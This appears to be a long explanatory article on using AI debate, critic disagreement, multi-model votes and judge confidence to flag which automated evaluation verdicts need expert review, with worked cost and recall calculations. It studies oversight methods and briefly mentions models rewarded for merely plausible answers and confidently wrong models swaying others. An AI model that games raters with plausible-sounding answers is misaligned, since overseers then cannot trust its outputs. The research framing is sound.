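# Using AI debate to decide which evaluation items need expert review

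## Why send only some evaluation items to experts

An evaluation of an AI model consists of a set of tasks and a way to mark the model's answers. A script can mark a multiple-choice test, but marking a page of reasoning about a hard science question requires knowledge of the field, and people with that knowledge are scarce and expensive. Evaluators therefore often use a second AI system to do the marking, which is quick and cheap but makes mistakes.

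One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human or machine judge decides. Every answer would be debated, and a human expert would review those where the debaters disagree or the judge is left unsure. The machine's marking would stand for the rest. No published study appears to have combined AI debaters, a judge and real experts in this way, so the evidence comes from studies of the parts.

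Suppose a model has answered 1,000 hard science questions. Each answer is an *item*. An AI procedure has labelled each item correct or incorrect, and this label is the item's *automated verdict*. The evaluators know scientists who could check the verdicts but can't get enough of their time to check them all, so they need a *flag*, a signal that picks out the items an expert should see.

### What a check costs

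For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 evaluators, all with at least some doctoral-level training, to grade proofs that five AI models had written for 272 mathematical problems. Grading more than 1,300 proofs took more than 1,000 hours, or roughly 45 minutes per proof, including second opinions. At that pace, grading the 1,000 science answers would take about 750 hours, or nineteen full weeks of one scientist's work. Suppose the evaluators can pay for 150 hours. Then the scientists read 200 answers, and the automated verdict is final for the other 800.

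Professional work can cost more to check. GDPval is OpenAI's test of models on tasks from 44 occupations, in which graders compare a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that one comparison took over an hour on average. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which reworks GDPval's time figures, gives 109 minutes for reviewing a piece of work that takes an expert 404 minutes to produce. For the main results, the OpenAI team collected nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model. Because of the expense, they released an automated grader, but they do not regard it as a full substitute for the experts.

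In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gives the general argument for treating this as a budgeting problem. Scalable oversight refers to methods of checking very capable and knowledgeable AI systems. Shlegeris thinks the more central case is an AI that takes a great many actions, any one of which a person could eventually evaluate, but only by spending far too long on it. Discussions of scalable oversight tend instead to picture an AI whose actions no human could understand. In Shlegeris's case, a technique such as debate should improve the checking done per hour of human time. Somebody has to decide how much labour to spend per action, and that budget determines how subtle a fault the checking can detect.

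Shlegeris acknowledges a limit to this argument. If a fault is so subtle that the project's whole budget could not uncover it, it makes no difference whether checking is too expensive or impossible. Exam-style science questions are rarely like that, since a specialist with enough time can usually settle them. Shlegeris also writes about a budget per action and does not discuss flags. Sending only some items to experts extends his argument, because the budget per item then varies from nothing to a full review. This is worthwhile only if an inexpensive method can indicate where the experts' time will help most.

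Examiners have long used disagreement as such a signal. In large essay examinations, two readers commonly score each essay independently, and a third reads it only if their marks differ by more than a set margin, which means at least one mark must be off. Gonzalez and colleagues used much the same rule for proofs, with two independent experts per problem wherever possible and a third to settle disagreements. In the AI version, machines replace the first two readers. This saves human time but is also risky, because an item on which the machines agree may never reach a human.

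Some benchmark builders already use a simpler rule to decide which answers experts review. *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026) describes scoring in two stages, in which a script grades the answers that exact matching can settle and domain experts review the rest. Answers go to experts if they have a complex structure or if several phrasings would be acceptable. This rule doesn't help with 1,000 free-form science answers, because all of them would go to experts. The evaluators need a signal that shows how doubtful each verdict is.

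### Debate, its judge, and consultancy

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to mark directly. In the simplest version, two AI agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Since only one agent can win, each gains from exposing the other's errors. The judge's instructions can be as simple as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

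Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. One agent answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The Alaska agent points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali agent replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to consider everything relevant to the choice, because the agents do the searching and each has a reason to bring up the fact that defeats its opponent's answer. This depends on the paper's central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues regard whether that is true in any given setting as an empirical question.

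The judge in the running example reads the arguments and gives a verdict, while the expert examines the answer itself. A judge may be a layperson or an AI model weaker than the debaters, but an expert knows the subject. Irving and colleagues expected human time to run short even for judging, so they suggested training a model to imitate the human judge and decide most of the debates.

A judge can also report how confident they are in the verdict. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human judges put a probability on each of two answers before the debate and again on every turn. Each judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to prolong the debate. Ignoring the small penalty for length, a judge who ends at 90% on the right answer loses 0.15 points, one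 who ends at 50% loses 1, and one who ends at 90% on the wrong answer loses 3.3. Under this rule judges do best, on average, by reporting their true beliefs, so a reported 60% is a sign of real doubt. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes a simpler method, in which human judges call a claim true or false and rate their confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after the exchange.

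Such numbers are useful only if the judge is well *calibrated*, meaning that verdicts given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael's goals for debate include extending what people can judge and having a judge calibrated well enough to avoid serious mistakes.

To test whether the second debater adds anything, Michael and colleagues devised a comparison without one, called *consultancy*. The judge talks with a single consultant, who argues for one of the two answers and has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong one. The consultant may write and quote twice as much per round as a debater, so the judge sees the same amount of material either way. They meant consultancy as a worst-case model of the usual training of AI assistants, in which people rate a model's outputs. Raters who cannot tell true answers from merely plausible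 ones will reward the model for sounding right.

### Who picks the side

Those debates assigned each debater an answer at random. *Assigned sides* suit an experiment because they guarantee that one debater argues for the truth and the other against it. Irving and colleagues also assigned sides in their first experiment, making one agent honest and the other a liar. Their proposal, however, uses *chosen sides*, where each agent argues for the answer it prefers. Both may prefer the same answer, and neither has to lie.

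Disagreement can't flag which items need expert review if the debaters are assigned sides, because they will disagree on every item. Under the definitions in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an exchange in which neither side may concede always ends in disagreement. Applied to the science questions, such a flag would send all 1,000 items to the scientists. Jiang and colleagues instead propose that two AI consultants start from different answers, look for the premise or step on which they differ, and at each turn either keep their answer or adopt the other's. The consultants can therefore come to agree, though possibly on the wrong answer.

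Letting one debater choose its answer is not enough to identify the items that need expert review. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) describes *open debate*, in which one debater picks the answer it prefers and the opponent must argue for the other, and *open consultancy*, in which a lone consultant argues for the answer it prefers. Both are closer than assigned sides to how developers might use these methods in training. But because the opponent in an open debate always has to oppose, its opposition gives no information about the item.

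*Proposer-critic debate* removes that last constraint. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a version in which a proposer writes a solution to a problem. A critic, which writes no solution of its own, checks the proposer's and commits to agreeing or disagreeing with it before any speeches begin. The two then debate for two rounds, writing simultaneously so that neither sees the other's current speech, and neither may change position. The judge rules on whether the proposer's solution is correct. Unlike in the winner-takes-all game of 2018, both debaters can win or both can lose.

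This format can be used to mark evaluation items with almost no changes. The model under evaluation has already supplied the proposed answer, another AI system can act as critic, and the judge's ruling becomes the automated verdict. Elasky and colleagues intended the format for labelling answers as correct or incorrect to provide a training signal, and they did not send anything to experts.

### Two flags, and what they ask of a debate

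An item gets a *disagreement flag* when the debaters take different positions on it. In proposer-critic debate, that means the critic disagrees with the proposer's answer. If debaters can change positions during the debate, the evaluators also have to decide when to check for disagreement. If two systems disagree at the start and agree at the end, the item gets a flag only if the evaluators check at the start.

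The *uncertainty flag* sends an item to an expert when the judge's final probability that the answer is correct falls within a band the evaluators choose, say from 20% to 80%. Irving and colleagues came close to this idea in 2018, while worrying that people might just believe what they already thought. They wrote that if people judge debates better on some questions than on others, knowing which questions nobody can judge confidently may be sufficient.

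An item can get one flag without the other. Suppose the critic disputes the answer to question 17, but the judge reads the dispute and is 95% sure that the answer is correct. That item gets only the disagreement flag. On question 18, the critic endorses the answer but gives weak reasons, and the judge is only 60% sure that it is correct, so the item gets only the uncertainty flag. Evaluators could send experts every item with at least one flag, or only those with both, depending on how many expert hours they have.

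Most research on debate aims for a more ambitious use, in which the debate's outcome counts on every item. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes such a plan for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. Judged debates supply the reward that trains the system, and debates continue during deployment to evaluate every answer and action. This plan needs judges, or models that simulate them, who reward correct answers with few errors across the whole range of questions they face.

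When debate is used only to flag items for expert review, the judge can be wrong quite often, provided that its wrong verdicts are mostly the doubtful ones. If a judge erred on 150 of the 1,000 science answers and all 150 were among the 200 sent to the scientists, careful scientists could correct them all. Another judge might err on only 30 but be sure of its verdict each time, with a critic that agreed. That debate would be far more accurate, but its flags would not catch any of the errors.

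## Counting the expert time saved and the errors missed

Whether a flag is worth having depends on how many wrong verdicts it catches and how many items it sends to experts. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 automated verdicts on the science answers are wrong, and the flag sends the scientists 200 items, including 70 of the wrong verdicts. To keep the counting simple, assume also that the scientists are always right and spend the same time on every item. Real experts make mistakes and may need longer on flagged items.

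### The four outcomes

Each of the 1,000 items falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the automated verdict is right and whether the item is flagged for expert review.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Verdict right | 130 | 770 | 900 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The scientists correct 70 verdicts and confirm 130. At 45 minutes an item, the confirmations take 97.5 of their 150 hours. The 30 wrong verdicts that weren't flagged remain uncorrected, and nobody knows which ones they are. *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* (2015), a paper on classifiers that may decline to decide, sorts the declined cases the same way, into "true" rejects (the classifier's errors) and "false" rejects (cases it had right), which a perfect flag would not produce.

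Five measures follow from the table.

| Measure | Calculation | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate (f) | flagged items ÷ all items | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20% |
| Flag recall (R) | flagged wrong verdicts ÷ all wrong verdicts | 70 ÷ 100 = 70% |
| Lift | R ÷ f | 70% ÷ 20% = 3.5 |
| Coverage | 1 − f | 80% |
| Selective risk | unflagged wrong verdicts ÷ unflagged items | 30 ÷ 800 = 3.75% |

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines coverage and selective risk, which are standard terms for a classifier that may abstain. Lift can also be calculated from the flagged column, where 35% of the verdicts are wrong, compared with 10% overall, which is again a factor of 3.5.

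### Recall means little without the flag rate

A flag that catches 70% of the errors may be no better than chance, since sending 700 of the 1,000 items to the scientists at random also catches 70% on average. Sending all 1,000 catches every error. Both have a lift of 1. If the scientists instead read 200 items chosen at random, they would find about 20 wrong verdicts and leave about 80 among the other 800, so the error rate among the unreviewed items would still be 10%.

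Lift can mislead too. If 100 of 1,000 items are wrong, a flag that picks out ten of the wrong ones has a lift of 10 but misses the other 90.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, prove a small identity that ties the measures together. Write e for the error rate of the automated verdicts before any review. Out of N items, N·e·(1 − R) are wrong and unflagged, and N(1 − f) are unflagged, so

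selective risk = e(1 − R) ÷ (1 − f).

In the example, selective risk is 0.10 × 0.30 ÷ 0.80, or 3.75%. Once e and f are known, recall and selective risk can each be calculated from the other, so an evaluator who reports both a high recall and a low selective risk is reporting the same finding twice.

The error rate also limits how high recall and lift can go. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 720 answers, half of them wrong, and let simulated reviewers see 144. Even a perfect ranking could catch at most 144 of the 360 wrong answers, or 40%. Their ranking by estimated risk caught 39.5%, while random review caught 20%.

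The same ceiling explains an odd pair of results from Gulati and Wunder. They had three small open models solve maths problems and asked each model whether its own answer was right, with no debate. They ranked the answers by suspicion, using either the probability the model gave to "yes" or a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. When they flagged the most suspicious 5% of answers, the probe caught 48.7% of Gemma 3 12B's errors on GSM8K, a set of school word problems (a lift of 9.7), but only 10.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors on the harder MATH set (a lift of 2.0). Gemma got 6.1% of its problems wrong and Llama 49.4%. When half the answers are wrong, 5% of the answers can't contain much more than 10% of the errors, so nearly every answer the probe flagged for Llama must have been an error. Lifts are therefore only comparable between flags applied to the same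 items and the same automated verdicts.

### What the debates cost

With N items, a cost c_d for debating one item and a cost c_x for an expert to review one, the bill is

N(c_d + f·c_x),

because every item gets a debate and a fraction f also gets an expert. Sending everything to experts, with no debates, costs N·c_x. The flag is cheaper only if c_d + f·c_x is below c_x, that is, if

f < 1 − c_d ÷ c_x.

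Suppose a scientist costs $100 an hour and spends 45 minutes on each item, so c_x is $75. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates that a debate among 30 agents over three rounds costs about $0.001 per problem on a small self-hosted model and about $1.35 on a frontier reasoning model. We use these as the cheap and expensive cases. Both are high estimates, because two debaters and a judge need a much smaller exchange. The last row of the table keeps the $1.35 but assumes that a reviewer needs only two minutes per item, at $60 an hour.

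| Debate | Expert review | Full review of 1,000 items | Debates plus 200 reviews | Flag rate must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.001 | $75 | $75,000 | $15,001 | 99.999% |
| $1.35 | $75 | $75,000 | $16,350 | 98.2% |
| $1.35 | $2 | $2,000 | $1,750 | 32.5% |

When experts need 45 minutes per item, debate adds little to the total cost, which depends almost entirely on the flag rate. Debate makes up more of the cost when checking is quick. In the last row, a flag rate of 40% would bring the total to $2,150, more than the cost of having the reviewer read everything.

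The break-even condition is a weak test, because it compares bills and ignores errors. Full review leaves no wrong verdicts (given infallible experts) and the flag leaves 30. A fairer rival is to skip the debates and spend the same money on random review. That money covers a fraction f + c_d ÷ c_x of the items, so the flag wins only if its recall is higher than that. In the middle row, $16,350 buys 218 random reviews, which leave about 78 errors, and the flag is far ahead. In the bottom row, $1,750 buys 875 random reviews, which leave about 12. The debates would save $250 against full review and still be a bad purchase. (This supposes that a single cheap model could mark the remaining items with the same 10% error rate.)

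All of this assumes that someone needs the individual verdicts to be right. Evaluators who want only the model's overall accuracy can have the scientists mark a random sample. For a model that is right 80% of the time, a standard error of 2.5 points requires 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.025² = 256 marked answers, whether the test has 1,000 questions or 100,000. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compared that approach with having a second model mark everything and using human labels to estimate and correct for its mistakes. It tested 56 pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The second model reduced the number of human labels needed for only six pairs, and for those it saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. For the other 50, it would not have saved money at any price of human labour. *Cost-Optimal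 Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) also estimates an average, and asks the expensive rater for a label only when the label is worth its cost. Neither result counts against flagging items for people who will act on single verdicts, such as those publishing the marked answers or studying which questions the model failed.

### The risk-coverage curve

If the judge gives a probability for each item, an uncertainty flag lets evaluators choose how many items to send to the scientists, starting with the most doubtful. Each choice gives one value of coverage and one of selective risk, and plotting selective risk against coverage gives the *risk-coverage curve*. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) traces such a curve by sweeping a confidence threshold from 0 to 1, and reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage. A disagreement flag is usually a plain yes or no, so it gives a single point on this plot.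 If it sends fewer items than the scientists have time for, evaluators must choose the rest using another signal or at random.

For the running example, the table gives points on the curves for two invented flags, A and B, for random choice, and for a flag that ranks every wrong verdict above every right one.

| Coverage (items reviewed) | Random | Flag A | Flag B | Perfect flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
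| 100% (0) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 95% (50) | 10% | 7.4% | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| 90% (100) | 10% | 5.6% | 6.7% | 0% |
| 80% (200) | 10% | 3.75% | 3.75% | 0% |
| 60% (400) | 10% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 0% |

Every curve starts at 10%, the error rate with no review. Choosing items at random gives a flat line, and the further a curve drops below that line, the better the flag. A and B look identical at 80% coverage, but which one is better depends on how many items the experts have time to review. With time for only 50 reviews, the evaluators should prefer A, which leaves 70 errors to B's 80, but with time for 400 they should prefer B, which leaves 5 errors to A's 15.

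The curve also shows that later reviews find fewer errors for the same expert time. At $75 of scientists' time per review, Flag A's first 50 reviews find 30 errors, at $125 each. Going from 200 reviews to 400 finds another 15 errors, at $1,000 each.

Gulati and Wunder report a real case of this kind. For Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, the probe caught 40.2% of the errors at a 5% flag rate, and the model's own "yes" probability caught 30.8%. They could not tell the two apart at a 20% flag rate or by AUROC, the usual summary of a ranking, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. They prove that recall averaged over every flag rate from 0 to 100% equals e/2 + (1 − e) × AUROC. AUROC misses the difference at 5% because it weights a flag rate of 80% as heavily as one of 5%.

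Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue nearly the opposite. They think a single setting is fine for telling a patient how far to trust one accepted diagnosis, but that people who develop methods need a score for the whole curve. They see a flaw in the most common such score, the area under the risk-coverage curve. Suppose a judge is wrong about an item but more confident of it than of almost any other. The item stays unflagged as coverage shrinks, so selective risk divides that error by fewer and fewer items. The error adds 1/1,000 to the risk when all 1,000 verdicts stand and 1/100 when only 100 do, so a few confident errors can dominate the area. Traub and colleagues propose always dividing by the total number of items, which they call *generalized risk*. In the running example that is 30 ÷ 1,000, or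 3%, where the selective risk is 3.75%. When they compared 13 confidence scores on six data sets, switching metrics substantially changed the ranking on five.

Of the finished set of 1,000 verdicts, 3% are wrong, but a user who looks up an unreviewed verdict has a 3.75% chance of getting a wrong one. Evaluators who already know their budget can choose between flags by comparing them at the flag rate that budget allows, which is more useful to them than an average over budgets they will never have. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026), a study of AI judges that check claims against evidence, similarly compares systems only at equal coverage and uses the same denominator for each. It also compares a veto on the judges' verdicts with 2,000 random vetoes of the same size, to test whether the veto picks out the right cases or merely acts often.

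### Wrong passes, wrong fails and the reject option

So far every error has counted the same, but there are two kinds. A *wrong pass* marks a wrong answer correct, and a *wrong fail* marks a correct answer incorrect. If the 100 errors are 70 wrong passes and 30 wrong fails, the model's score comes out four points too high. If there are 50 of each, they cancel out and the score is correct.

Debate may also change the mix of errors. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of strong debaters with a weaker judge. In the three where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges passed was 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points lower than under consultancy, while wrong fails stayed about the same. They care more about wrong passes because they want to use the verdicts as a training signal. A wrong pass teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a wrong fail only withholds a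 reward the model had earned. A company that uses an evaluation to decide whether a model is good enough to advise chemists would probably also worry more about wrong passes. Someone testing whether a model has a dangerous skill might worry more about wrong fails, since those make the model look less capable than it is.

A rule for handling such costs predates AI debate. Chow (1957), seeking the best possible system for recognising printed characters, assigned weights to errors, correct readings and *rejections*, where the machine declines to name the character. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) credit Chow's 1970 paper with the cost-based form of the idea, in which the machine should decline whenever the expected loss from its best guess exceeds the cost of declining. In the science example, declining means sending the item to a scientist.

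For yes-or-no verdicts, the rule sends an item to an expert when the probability of a yes falls within a certain band. Let c be the cost of a review divided by the cost of a wrong verdict. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through c = 0.2, where the machine should decide for itself only if the probability of a yes is above 80% or below 20%. If a scientist's review costs $75, this means a wrong verdict costs $375. That gives a reason for choosing the 20% to 80% band used earlier as an example of an uncertainty flag. If a wrong verdict cost less than $150, no item would be worth reviewing, because even a coin-toss verdict would lose less on average than the review costs.

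Chow's 1970 paper also explains the falling returns. As *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains, lowering the threshold for rejection removes errors quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Under Chow's rule, items at the edge of the band are just likely enough to be wrong to justify a review. At c = 0.2 that chance is one in five, so widening the band slightly adds about five reviews for each extra error caught. Flag A's last 200 reviews cost $1,000 per error caught, so they are not worth buying for evaluators who put the cost of a wrong verdict at $375.

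The band shifts when the two kinds of error have different costs. Suppose a wrong pass costs $1,500 and a wrong fail costs $300. If p is the judge's probability that the answer is correct, the expected loss without review is (1 − p) × $1,500 for passing the item and p × $300 for failing it. A review is unnecessary only if one of these losses is below $75. So the judge can pass an item without review only if p is above 95%, and fail it without review only if p is below 25%. An item at 90% now needs a review, which it didn't when all errors cost $375, while an item at 22% no longer needs one.

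Evaluators often can't say what a wrong verdict costs in dollars. Franc and colleagues describe two versions of the problem that don't require a dollar figure. One fixes the highest acceptable selective risk and maximises coverage, and the other fixes coverage and minimises selective risk. They prove that all three versions have the same kind of solution: rank items by expected loss and reject those above some cut-off. The evaluators with 150 hours of scientists' time have a fixed coverage, so they should send the scientists the 200 items with the highest expected loss. These may not be the items whose verdicts are most likely to be wrong. At the costs above, a pass with a 10% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of $150, while a fail with a 40% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of $120. With coverage fixed, the evaluators need only the ratio between the two costs, five to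 one, to rank the items.

Park and colleagues rank answers by the probability of error times its severity times how easily a reviewer could correct it, divided by the effort the review takes. On their 720 answers, with 20% reviewed, ranking by this product left almost the same share of wrong answers unreviewed as ranking by risk alone, but it cut the share left uncorrected from 88% to 72%. Because the product favoured errors that were easy to correct, it left more of the severe ones uncorrected. Park and colleagues also planted the errors themselves and set the severity and ease of correction by error type, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how much real reviewers would gain. Dividing by review effort also applies to the science answers. If one answer takes 90 minutes to check and another takes 45, the longer one needs twice the expected loss to rank equally.

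Each of these refinements depends more heavily on the judge's probabilities. When all errors are equally serious and the number of reviews is fixed, only the order of the items matters, so a badly calibrated score does no harm if it ranks them correctly, as Gulati and Wunder point out. Chow's band requires accurate probabilities, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off. Fumera and colleagues proposed a separate threshold for each class, which here would mean one for passes and one for fails.

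When a wrong pass and a wrong fail have different costs, an overconfident judge can change which items are reviewed first, even if the number of reviews is fixed. Suppose a wrong pass costs $1,500 and a wrong fail costs $300. The judge passes one item, reporting a 98% chance that it should pass when the figure should be 90%, and fails another, reporting 33% when the figure should be 40%. This lowers the estimated loss from $150 to $30 on the passed item and from $120 to $99 on the failed one. The scientists then review the failed item first and may never reach the passed one, even though it puts more money at risk.

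## Disagreement between debaters as the flag

Debaters with assigned sides disagree on every item, so a disagreement flag has to rest on positions that the systems chose for themselves.

### When to record the positions

Positions that the systems choose themselves also lose their value if the systems see each other's positions before evaluators record them. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) asked seven models from seven providers to mark 600 pieces of code as correct or incorrect. Shu established the correct answers by running each piece against a full set of tests. Each model worked alone in the first round, then decided again in each of three further rounds after seeing the other six verdicts and short excerpts of the reasoning.

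All seven models gave a readable verdict in every round on 291 pieces. On those, they were unanimous 39.5% of the time when working alone and 95.2% of the time after one exchange, while the majority's accuracy barely changed (91.8% to 92.4%). The majority was wrong on 24 pieces at the start, and at least one model dissented on 16 of them. After the third exchange, the majority was wrong on 22 pieces and all 22 verdicts were unanimous, so looking for disagreement only at the end would have caught none of these errors.

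The models converged even without each other's arguments. In another version, Shu had each model take a second careful look with no information about the others, and unanimity still rose from 43.2% to 83.6%. So the position to save is the one each model gives before any prompt invites it to reconsider.

Some models also fail to give a usable verdict. Shu dropped 277 of the 600 pieces after the first exchange for this reason. The panel had initially split 4–3 on 31.1% of the dropped pieces, against 3.7% of those that stayed. One model was involved in 256 of the 277 failures, so the difference may reflect that model more than contested code in general. Still, evaluators who quietly discard unreadable responses would lose some of their most doubtful items, and Shu suggests sending repeated failures to a human.

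### Two systems

The simplest approach has two systems mark each item separately and flags the items on which they disagree. Suppose both mark the 1,000 science answers as correct or incorrect, and the first system's marks become the automated verdicts. Each system is wrong on 100 items, including 60 that both get wrong. They disagree on 80 items, 40 where only the first system is wrong and 40 where only the second is. The flag rate is 8%, the flag recall is 40%, and the lift is 5.

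Now suppose they share only 20 errors. They disagree on 160 items, and the flag catches 80 of the 100 wrong verdicts, so the lift is still 5. When two equally accurate systems give yes-or-no marks, half of their disagreements are errors by the first system, however many errors they share. The lift is therefore always 1/(2e), where e is the error rate. Shared errors do reduce recall, but an evaluator who looked only at the flagged items would find half of the verdicts wrong in both cases and could not tell that one flag had missed 20 errors and the other 60.

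Two systems can also solve the question without seeing the answer under evaluation. If both are wrong, they may be wrong in different ways, which also counts as disagreement, so this version can catch errors that yes-or-no marks miss. However, somebody has to decide whether two differently worded answers are equivalent, which isn't easy for a page of scientific reasoning.

A critic, by contrast, reads the proposed answer and then agrees or disagrees with it. In the proposer-critic experiments of Elasky and colleagues, most of the critics' mistakes were endorsements of wrong answers, and invented objections to right ones were rarer. This is the worse direction for a flag, because when the critic wrongly agrees, no expert sees the item. A system that solves the question from scratch can't be led astray by an answer it hasn't read, but it has to be capable of solving the question. The models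 in those experiments solved 60% to 74% of the problems alone and were right 76% to 91% of the time when checking. (The gap flatters checking somewhat, since guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right.)

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a small test of whether a second AI system's objections point experts to errors. The pipeline did not include debate. An AI verifier accepted 14,274 medical claims, and experts checked 100 of them blind. Of the 11 claims that a second AI checker had disputed, 3 were wrong (27.3%), compared with 2 of the 89 drawn at random (2.2%). This suggests that the objections did point to errors, but the evidence is thin, since one error more or less would change the twelvefold difference a lot.

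Agreement among several systems can also flag an item if it contradicts the existing verdict. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) applies this to a benchmark's answer key. On 134 of 1,500 questions (8.9%), every model with a readable answer chose the same option, and that option differed from the key. The paper treats these questions as candidates for human review, since the models may all have made the same mistake.

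### Three or more systems

With three or more systems, evaluators can use the vote itself as the flag. The fullest published test is a Yale thesis, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026). On a prediction market, people bet on whether an event will happen, and someone must then rule on whether it did. Kota had three language models make these rulings: DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and a small OpenAI model, named GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the tables. They ruled on 1,189 yes-or-no questions from the exchange Kalshi, and Kota treated Kalshi's own rulings as correct. For each question, the models got the same packet of up to ten web sources, and each returned a yes or no, a confidence between 0 and 1, and its reasoning.

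The best single model was right on 82.42% of questions, and a majority vote on 82.93%. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 83.43%, the best result in the thesis but only six questions better than the plain majority. If the three models had erred independently, a majority would have been right about 91% of the time. But the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.529 to 0.689, and Llama was also wrong on 77.0% of the questions DeepSeek got wrong.

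These overlaps limit any flag that depends on disagreement. With DeepSeek's ruling as the automated verdict and Llama as the second opinion, the flag would have caught about 23% of DeepSeek's errors. With the OpenAI model as the second opinion, whose errors overlapped less with DeepSeek's, it would have caught about 34%. All three models agreed on 978 questions and were wrong on 114 of them, so even a flag based on disagreement among all three would have missed those errors. If the models' errors had been independent, they would have been wrong together on only about 7.

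Sending every split vote to a person flags 211 questions (17.7%), and the majority was wrong on 89 of them. Those 89 are 43.8% of the 203 errors, a lift of 2.5 over random selection. Recall was lower on some subjects. On the 50 questions about companies, the majority was wrong 21 times but the models split on only 10 questions, so the flag missed at least 11 errors.

Unanimous votes can be much less reliable on harder questions. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), repeated votes were unanimous on 59% of the questions in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a much harder set, the votes were unanimous on 29% of questions, and 79.0% of those answers were wrong.

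More voters don't automatically make a better flag. In Shu's first round, at least one of the seven models dissented on 176 of the 291 pieces, so flagging every dissent gives a flag rate of 60%, a recall of 67% and a lift of only 1.1. Flagging only 4–3 splits is much more selective. Over all 600 pieces, the majority was right on 65.3% of the 98 closest votes and 85.5% of the rest, which gives a flag rate of 16%, a recall of 32% and a lift of 1.9. A lone dissent was a weak sign of error here, so evaluators using seven voters must choose how much dissent should trigger a flag.

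Kota also ran the three models with a round of discussion, in which each read the others' reasoning and could revise its answer. Accuracy fell by almost seven points, to 76.11%. Kota attributes this to confidently wrong models talking others out of right answers, but by the thesis's own count, the models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. A net loss of two answers can't explain the drop, so the models' first answers in that run must already have been less accurate. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effect of discussion, and better-controlled experiments are needed to measure it.

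The run does, however, support recording positions early. The models disagreed at first on 187 questions and agreed on 58 of them after discussion, but the agreed answer was wrong on 25 of those 58 (43%). An evaluator who checked for disagreement only after the discussion would not have flagged these 58 questions, although their error rate was close to that of the 129 on which the models still disagreed, where 47% of the final answers were wrong.

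### Adding stated confidence

Kota's best-known figure, 97.87% accuracy on 47% of the questions, comes from adding confidence to the vote. The thesis averages the three models' stated confidence on each question and divides the questions at the median, 0.91. Its accuracy figures for the four groups convert into these counts:

| Vote and average confidence | Questions | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
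| Unanimous, high | 563 | 12 |
| Unanimous, low | 415 | 102 |
| Split, high | 46 | 20 |
| Split, low | 165 | 69 |
| Total | 1,189 | 203 |

Kota proposes accepting the machine's ruling only for the 563 questions in the top row and having people review the other 626, a flag rate of 53%. Those 626 questions contain 191 of the 203 errors, so the flag recall is 94% and the lift is (191/203) ÷ (626/1,189), or just under 1.8. The selective risk falls from 17.1% with no review to 2.1%. The lift is lower than the split-vote flag's 2.5, but the maximum possible at a flag rate of 53% is 1.9.

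Kota calls agreement the single strongest predictor of accuracy. This holds for errors found per question reviewed, since 42% of the split questions had a wrong majority, against 29% of the low-confidence ones. But low confidence catches most of the errors. Sending all 580 low-confidence questions to a person, regardless of the vote, would catch 171 errors, a recall of 84% and a lift of 1.7. Adding the 46 split questions with higher confidence would catch 20 more. Evaluators who could review only a quarter of the questions would catch about 57% of the errors using Kota's ranking, which puts split votes first and then goes by confidence.

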